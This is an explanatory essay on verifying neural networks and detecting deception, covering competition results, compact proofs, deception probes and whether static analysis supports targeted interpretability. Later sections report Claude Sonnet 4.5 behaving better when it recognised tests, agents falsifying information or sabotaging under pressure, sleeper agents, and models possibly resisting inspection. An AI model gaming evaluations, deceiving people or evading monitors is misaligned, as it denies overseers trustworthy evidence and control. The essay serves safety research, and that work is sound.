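Researchers have compared their tools in a yearly competition since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The results for July 2026 appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and cover 13 tools. For each question, a tool had to prove a property or find an input that violates it before time ran out. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. These are some of its results:

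| Network | Parameters | Time per question | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
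| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

(Parameters are the numbers set in training, mostly weights.)

Tools have become much faster at checking the collision-avoidance networks. Each network takes five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft and recommends a turn. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. Three tools now settle all 186, taking less than two minutes per property.

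The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN answered every question about VGGNet-16, though some of those questions allow only a single pixel to change. It left 77 of 200 questions open about the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply activations by each other and use smoother functions than ReLU, which are harder to bound with straight lines. The organisers of the transformer test had also removed the easy cases and those where they could find a violation.

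Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This result deserves caution, because no other tool got beyond 123 and the test contains few violations that would expose a wrong proof. Elsewhere in the competition, the judges marked ten of ACT's answers as incorrect.

Eight of the 13 tools, including ACT, gave at least one answer that was wrong or that claimed a violation without a valid example. Even α,β-CROWN made one mistake, in a test whose designers had deliberately hidden hard-to-find violations. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, made no mistakes and settled 3,108 questions. Two researchers built it in two months by having the language model Claude write the code.

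Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this can reduce its accuracy. One such network in the competition sorts small colour images into ten categories. It gets 57 percent of them right, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35 percent stay right when every pixel changes by up to 8/255 of its range.

### How far away language models are

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. The transformer language model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion, nearly 2,900 times as many.

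Text is also a difficult input because no interval describes every way to phrase a request, whereas one can describe every slightly brighter version of an image. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10<sup>47</sup> texts of ten tokens. In the worst case, a sound tool that only runs the model and examines its outputs would have to try all of them, so it needs a set of inputs with a structure it can exploit.

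The competition's sentence classifiers show one way around the problem. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Researchers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box containing the resulting lists of numbers. The tools had to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Such a proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. The 662 violations are hard to interpret, because a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

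*BEAVER* (2025) gives sound results for real language models by bounding only the probability that a model produces a forbidden output. A language model generates text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. BEAVER extends incomplete answers step by step and keeps two totals, the probability of the answers found to break the rule and that of the answers found to respect it. If these totals are 2 percent and 90 percent, the true probability of a violation is between 2 and 10 percent. Further steps can only narrow this range. BEAVER worked on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for rules about leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. The range applies to a single prompt, so each new prompt needs a new calculation.

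### Compact proofs

A proof about a network's behaviour on all possible inputs is feasible if the inputs are simple enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof runs each network on all of them and shows that the networks are right 99.92 percent of the time on average. Running a network on every input is impossible for larger tasks, so the researchers looked for shorter proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy.

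The researchers first used mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, to work out how the networks solve the task. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each item in the input contributes to the output. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The network then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest one dominates the output.

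The first way to reduce the number of cases relies on how attention works. Suppose the input is 5, 20, 8, 11. The network has to output 20, the largest number, and it reads its answer at the last position, which holds 11. Because attention takes a weighted average, the 5 and the 8 together cannot disturb the answer more than the worse of the two could alone. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on related sequences with at most three different numbers, such as 5, 20, 5, 11 and 8, 20, 8, 11, it is right on the original too. The proof then has to cover only the combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, at most 64<sup>3</sup>, or 262,144.

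Even shorter proofs avoid going through all these combinations. They use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, and treat all sufficiently small numbers together by assuming the worst of them. The averages for the 151 networks were:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
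| Use the full explanation | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder addition of bounds | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second, and its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so the drop reflects only how much of their accuracy each proof fails to establish.

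The last two rows differ because the cruder method has a problem familiar from interval arithmetic. To find the smallest possible value of `f(x, y) + g(y, z)`, it minimises the two terms separately, which lets `y` have different values in each. The better method averages `g` over all values of `z` and moves this average, which depends only on `y`, into the first term. It then minimises only the small remainder of `g` separately.

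Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network. Among proofs of equal length on different networks, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher when the network's attention more closely matched the simple description "depends only on size". A proof can therefore test an explanation, because it has to use the worst possible value for whatever the explanation leaves out.

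This worst-case rule is also the main obstacle. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Simplifying the final product causes only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each table separately, which would have taken less computation, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing. The errors mostly do not build up like this in the real network, but nobody has a short explanation of why. These networks have only one layer, and more layers would give the errors more chances to grow.

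*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general way to judge explanations of networks, because a good explanation should give a tight bound that takes little computation to prove. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes later work on networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In that work, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

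People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to automate the work with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations of many layers at once as combinations of a few features. The proof goes through the layers in order. At each one, the bound on the total error is

new bound = K × old bound + error added by this layer

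where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, more than a thousand times the error of a single layer.

In a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron, while the proof accounts for only the strongest. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input on one feature. This raised the strongest feature's share from 30 to 80 percent but made the description of the activations about 20 percent less accurate. The remaining errors are too large for a proof about the whole model.

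### Testing an explanation with axioms

An explanation that is not good enough for a proof may still be right almost all the time. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, adapt abstract interpretation to test for this. They treat an explanation as a second program that people can read and that has the same sequence of steps as the network. As in the Cousots' theory, a function α translates the network's activations into the readable program's terms, and a function γ translates back. The explanation has to satisfy four axioms on nearly all inputs:

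- After each step, translating the network's activations gives what the readable program has computed from the same input.
- The same holds for each step alone, when the readable program starts from a translation of the network's own activations.
- Replacing the first steps of the network with those of the readable program leaves the final answer unchanged.
- So does replacing any single step.

Testing single steps is not enough, because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong 2 percent of the time, the whole sequence could be wrong up to 20 percent of the time.

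Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a transformer with two blocks of layers that they had trained on a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. The input is a formula such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)", and the network must determine whether the formula can be made true by setting each letter to true or false. The formulas had ten bracketed parts and up to five letters, and the network classified 99.76 percent of them correctly.

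The first block reads the formula and stores the content of each bracket. The second tests possible solutions. Five letters allow only 32 combinations of true and false, and 34 neurons respond to formulas that particular combinations make true. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network classifies the formula as solvable.

For the first block, the explanation gave the right brackets for all 80,000 test formulas, if the order of the two letters in a bracket is ignored. For the 34 neurons, the researchers compared two explanations. The simple one lists, for each neuron, the combinations that switch it on. The detailed one also includes combinations that make a neuron less active. These are upper limits on the error rates, with 95 percent confidence:

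| Test of the 34 neurons | Simple explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Keeping the network's answer after replacing these steps | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple explanation reproduces the network's answers better but describes its neurons considerably less accurately, so someone who tested only the answers would have chosen it.

Unlike the soundness condition for programs, the axioms allow exceptions, and the error rates hold only for inputs similar to the test formulas. The result also depends on when two internal values count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a well-known explanation of a network that does modular addition. The explanation passed perfectly when values counted as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. It failed for one step on essentially every input when the values were instead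 rounded to one decimal place.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that checks a network's activations for one trait, such as deception. It does not require an explanation of the network. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and flags the trait if the total exceeds a threshold.

One simple way to find the coefficients, described in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), is to subtract the average activations for honest answers from those for deceptive ones. Suppose there are only two activations, with averages of (1, 2) for honest answers and (3, 1) for deceptive ones. The coefficients are then 2 and −1. The average honest answer scores 0 and the average deceptive one scores 5, so 2.5 is a natural threshold. A new answer with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4 and triggers an alarm. Real probes use thousands of activations, and many choose the coefficients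 with a statistical method called logistic regression. People can apply the approach to any trait for which they can collect labelled examples, including whether a request is harmful.

A probe, like a bug-finder, is judged by its missed cases and false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents working under pressure, some of which had falsified information. The probes read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model that was given the records, rather than those of the agent itself, a Gemini model.

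| What the probe looks for | False alarms on neutral turns | Records caught | Records missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 2% | 56.8% | 43.2% |
| Falsification | 1% | 18.9% | 81.1% |
| Falsification, concealment or evasive answers | 2% | 35.9% | 64.1% |

A useful detector must keep false alarms rare, and at a false alarm rate of 2 percent, the falsification probe misses most cases. It does much better on a common overall measure, giving a randomly chosen record with falsification a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral case 97.9 percent of the time. Even a 2 percent rate may be too high, because it applies to each turn. If false alarms were independent, an honest agent would trigger at least one in about a third of 20-turn tasks.

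*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports stronger results with probes trained on up to 152,980 examples of true and false statements. It compares them with other ways to detect that an agent has begun to deceive or sabotage, including a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the agent's steps after the deception or sabotage began than any alternative did. The advantage over the Kimi K3 monitor was largest for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, at 25 to 28 percentage points. Probes and monitors were closer when compared on overall rankings, where the probes did better for two of the three largest models.

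A probe may detect a different property from the one its makers intended. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier linear probes and finds that some presented as deception detectors had in effect learned from examples of lies. Lying and deception are different, because a truthful answer can mislead by leaving something out, and a false statement may deceive no one, such as when a user asks the model to play a character who believes the Earth is flat.

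Deception may be too broad for one probe to detect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how well probes rank deceptive answers above honest ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best single probe for all types of deception improved the score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. They advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. Even a well-matched probe can fail on inputs unlike its training examples or on inputs designed to fool it.

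## Does the precedent support targeted interpretability?

Targeted interpretability uses a network's internals to answer one question about it. A probe for deception, for example, leaves almost everything else about the network unexplained. Exhaustive interpretability aims to identify everything a network represents and computes. Static analysis offers a precedent for the targeted approach, since Astrée, Coverity and Infer all answer narrow questions about programs without a complete account of how those programs work. The precedent gives much stronger support for using targeted interpretability to find problems than for using it to prove that there are none.

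### Listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains that someone might want a complete account of a model so that they could be confident it will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. The paper proposes listing all the model's features, the separate things it represents, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. With a complete list, researchers could make statements about every feature and perhaps show that the model contains no dangerous circuit (a group of connected features that together compute something). The list might also reveal dangers nobody had thought of. Researchers call this approach enumerative safety.

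In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes the goal as a claim such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers the worst case, including inputs unlike any in the training data, whereas machine learning usually measures average performance. Olah calls the idea "vague, highly speculative". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly hopes that looking inside a model might let people systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. People now discover jailbreaks only by trying them.

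If each neuron represented one feature, a list of neurons would be enough. But networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose that two neurons store three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The text is in German | 1 | 0 |
| The text is about cooking | 0 | 1 |
| The model is deceiving the user | 1 | 1 |

When both neurons are active, the model may be deceiving the user or processing a German recipe. This ambiguity can have little effect on the network's performance if German recipes are rare. Someone who lists the neurons individually gets two entries and misses the deception.

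Superposition is also a problem for targeted methods. A simple detector might measure the cosine similarity between a model's activations and those from known cases of deception. Cosine similarity is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the table, the similarity between "German" and "deceiving" is about 0.71, so the detector could flag any German text as deceptive.

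The main tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activations as combinations of many more features, only a few of which are active at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. But current methods explain only a fraction of what a model does, and they need a lot of computing. Training a related tool on a model with 9 billion parameters, for example, can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips.

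### A change of course at Google DeepMind

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. It now chooses problems that seem important for making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress on them. The post uses a case from Anthropic to explain the change.

When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's activations that went with this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The true rate may be different, because the subtraction only partly removed the problem.

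The researchers did not need to explain how the model recognises tests, let alone how the rest of it works. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, says he no longer expects anyone to understand models well enough to give "robust guarantees". His remark assumes that a guarantee requires nearly complete understanding, which Astrée gives us reason to question.

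### The argument from static analysis

Interpretability researchers rarely draw on static analysis. One blog essay that comes close is *Humility about the unknowable*, which uses Rice's theorem to argue that full interpretability is out of reach and that researchers should work on tractable parts of the problem, such as flagging deception. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* treats language models as engineered software, which people could modify while preserving formally specified properties. Since few authors have spelled out the argument, this version is a reconstruction:

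1. Engineers have established narrow properties of large programs without anyone understanding those programs completely.
2. They could do this because the programs had an exact meaning, the property was stated in the same terms, and the analyser used a suitable abstraction.
3. Neural networks can meet these conditions too.
4. The properties that matter most for safety are narrow in this sense.

If all this is true, researchers can establish important safety properties of a network without understanding it completely. The strong version of this conclusion is that they can prove a property, as Astrée proved the absence of run-time errors. The weak version is that they can detect many violations, as Infer does, but will miss others.

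### Covering a program without understanding it

Astrée's analysis had to cover every line of the program, and the invariant for one main loop filled 4.5 megabytes. This might suggest that a proof about a network would require exhaustive interpretability after all.

Barez and colleagues illustrate the danger of partial coverage with a hypothetical case. Researchers examine 30 percent of a model's computations, find no deception circuit, and conclude that there is none, although one may be in the other 70 percent. Programmers make the same mistake when they trust an empty report from a bug-finder that skipped most of their files.

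An analyser can cover a program without information about what the program is for. Astrée did not use the Airbus engineers' knowledge of their program's purpose, and nobody has comparable knowledge of the inner parts of a language model. Where Astrée lacked information, it allowed for every possibility it could not rule out. A proof about a network would similarly have to account for every weight that could affect the result, but nobody would have to name every feature.

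Invariants that a computer checks also avoid part of a well-known argument against reverse engineering. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can grasp might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to be at least a billion times shorter than the model, and it would lose the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. This is a serious problem for explanations meant for people to read. It does not apply to a machine-checked invariant, which can be as long as necessary and has to cover the unusual cases.

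Sparse autoencoders do not provide this kind of coverage. Astrée replaced the library's code for the sine function with a model that covered every result the real function could return. An autoencoder likewise replaces the real network in the analysis, but it only approximates the network's activations. Barez and colleagues warn that it may reproduce a network's output by a different method. Finding no deception circuit in the autoencoder therefore does not show that the network has none.

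Worst-case assumptions about the parts of a system that an explanation leaves out can also make a guarantee too weak to be useful, as sometimes happened in the compact proofs for small transformers. Astrée avoided this because its designers understood the computations that recur in control software, such as digital filters, and built an abstract domain for each. The precedent therefore suggests that a proof needs a good understanding of the few kinds of computation that affect the property, but nobody has shown that the computations behind honesty in a language model fall into a few kinds.

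### Exact meaning and Rice's theorem

Networks meet one of the conditions better than most software, because the weights specify the whole calculation, apart from small rounding differences between computers. An analyser does not have to handle pointers, missing library code or operations that the language leaves undefined. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to the argument that networks are too complex to understand by noting that they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and so should be easier to understand than living things.

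Rice's theorem is not a major obstacle either. It rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program, but a safety team has one particular network to check. If that network reads a limited amount of text and computes one answer, someone could in principle check it by trying every input, but the number of possible inputs makes this impractical.

AI agents are harder to analyze because much of their behavior depends on things outside the network, such as notes they have written, web search results and the output of other programs. Astrée handles the outside world by assuming that each sensor can return any value in its range. The equivalent for an agent would be to allow any text, including text written to manipulate it. Most interesting properties probably fail for some such text, so the analysis could not prove them.

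### Defining deception

C defines division precisely, so a tool can find every division in a program and check the divisor. There is no agreed definition of deception in terms of a network's activations. A first attempt might be to define it as trying to mislead the user with a statement that the model internally represents as false. To apply this, an analyser would have to find where the network represents the truth of any possible statement, and decide what counts as the model's purpose. Olah suggests that people may be worried only about "deliberate" failures, but adds that it is very unclear how to capture this.

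"The model never deceives" is not a narrow property in the relevant sense, even though it is short to state. It resembles the requirement that a single faulty unit must not cause a dangerous command, which the software on Qantas Flight 72 violated. An analyser cannot extract either rule from the code. The precedent therefore does not currently support the strong conclusion for deception, and better verification tools alone would not change that.

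Some safety rules are easy to define, such as a rule that an agent must never delete a file without asking the user. But an ordinary program that intercepts the agent's commands can enforce this rule without looking inside the network. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* claims more generally that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Looking inside the network is most valuable when its outputs cannot settle the question, as with deception, but these cases tend to be the hardest to define.

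Detection can rely on an imperfect signal. Coverity's check for Heartbleed finds the bug by looking for byte swaps, which are only a rough sign that data came from outside the program. A probe can be similarly useful if the pattern it detects usually accompanies deception.

However, rough signs can mislead. Olah gives the example of a network that recognises dog heads. The layer before its dog-head detector has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe can combine these to predict very accurately whether a dog is present, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that this layer already represents dog heads. Olah therefore prefers to start with a network's small components instead of searching for a concept chosen in advance. The mistake hardly matters to someone who only wants to find photographs of dogs, unless the photographs include similar animals, such as foxes, which the probe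 may misclassify.

Defenders of targeted work argue that people can get evidence about whether a model is lying without understanding how it chooses between the words "is" and "was". Sceptics answer that such choices may be part of the lie. If a bridge has just become unsafe, changing "the bridge was safe" to "the bridge is safe" makes a true statement false. This is a fair objection to claims of proof, because nobody can rule out in advance that an unexplained part of the model matters. But incomplete evidence can still be useful, and probes already provide some.

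### Code that people write to be checked

Airbus's control programs follow restrictions that make them easier to analyse, whereas training puts no such limits on how a network represents or combines information. The network's operations are simple and repetitive, but superposition can hide what they are used for.

Some critics of reverse engineering compare it to trying to get a safe vehicle by modifying a healthy elephant instead of repairing a broken-down car. Like the elephant, a trained network works well, although nobody designed it to be understood. The critics argue that if intelligence depends on principles simple enough for people to recognise inside a network, it may be better to build a system from those principles directly. Software engineers who want provable safety also design for it from the start, and do not usually try to prove that tangled code is safe after it has passed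 its tests.

The usual reply is that nobody knows how to build a system from well-understood parts that is as capable as a trained network. Existing attempts are much less capable, and recognising a mechanism may be easier than inventing one. When the goal is proof, however, the history of Astrée supports the critics. It reached zero alarms on programs written under strict rules, but even closely related aircraft software produced thousands of alarms.

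One compromise is to train networks that are easier to analyse. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes how to remove superposition from small networks by penalising total activation during training. The network then drops its least important features instead of squeezing them in, and performs worse. Barez and colleagues describe later methods that change a network's design or training to make it easier to understand, for example by setting most of its weights to zero. It remains unclear whether such methods can lead to a complete understanding.

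Static analyzers can detect bugs in code that was not written with analysis in mind. Coverity and Infer found thousands of bugs in such code.

### Faults that hide

Unlike a division by zero in a program, a model's bad behaviour may become rarer when someone is looking for it, as the test results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed. In that case the activations revealed what the model's behaviour did not, but activations might become misleading too. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may learn to resist inspection, for example by spreading a computation over many components. Even if the model doesn't plan this, training may favour deception that a detector misses if developers reward the network for low scores on that detector.

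A sound proof would cover every input, so it would hold whether or not the model was trying to evade the check. A detector's record is less reliable evidence, because it predicts future performance only if future cases resemble past ones. Facebook could also count some of the bugs its tools had missed because those bugs eventually caused crashes, whereas successful deception may never be discovered.

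Static analysis is only a partial precedent for targeted interpretability. Attackers search for vulnerabilities that security tools miss, but they rarely write the vulnerable code. A closer parallel would be a programmer who hides a back door and knows which analyser the company uses. An analyser's success with accidental bugs is poor evidence that it would find that back door.

Researchers can partly make up for this by planting problems themselves. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. They also report that probes can detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a certain signal appears. As with tests on planted bugs, the researchers know the right answer, but a planted goal may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

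### Dangers that nobody has named

A targeted check also doesn't detect problems outside its target. When Facebook measured Zoncolan, nearly all the severe security bugs the tool missed were of kinds it had no rule for. The best reason to keep working on exhaustive interpretability is that it might reveal unknown dangers.

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety requires insight into how a system works as a whole, because testers cannot try every situation and explanations of single decisions do not predict what happens in new situations. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. Researchers studying the model's internals found neurons that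 respond both to a thing and to its written name, which explained the error and made similar ones predictable.

The case is good evidence for looking inside networks, but it does not show that people must understand a whole network, because one discovery about one group of neurons explained the failure. The researchers needed a broad search to find those neurons, since a check designed for some other fault would not have led to them. Similarly, in static analysis, people discover a new kind of bug by reviewing code or investigating an accident, and then write a rule that finds other examples.

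### What counts as progress

Hendrycks and Hiscott also object to reverse engineering because of its record. Researchers spent months analysing a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They found a group of components that seemed to perform the task, but these worked less well when its format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. This is a form of targeted interpretability, so their argument largely supports the targeted approach.

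Some researchers still aim to understand networks fully. Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers are finding simpler circuits that describe the network more faithfully, and that full understanding makes it much easier to see what is really going on. But it is hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful, even for a small network. Barez and colleagues describe a network trained on group operations, for which researchers published an explanation in 2023. Another team judged it incomplete in 2024 and proposed a replacement, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

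The DeepMind team now relies on what it calls proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mainly trying to make them reproduce a model's activations more accurately with few active features. In hindsight, the team could not say what a given improvement meant for safety. It learned more when it tested the prediction that probes built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found it mostly false.

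Some readers of the team's post saw the change as another step away from trying to solve the whole problem of AI safety. Others replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements. Both could be right, since a better detector may prevent harm and still fall far short of guaranteeing safety.

For detectors, the most useful lesson from static analysis may be to measure what a tool adds in practice, as Facebook and Google did by tracking fix rates and unwanted reports. The relevant comparison is with methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, and evidence that targeted interpretability improves on them is still limited. Barez and colleagues report that giving a model written instructions often controls its behaviour better than changing its activations does, and that AI agents investigating other models have so far gained no clear benefit from tools that read activations.
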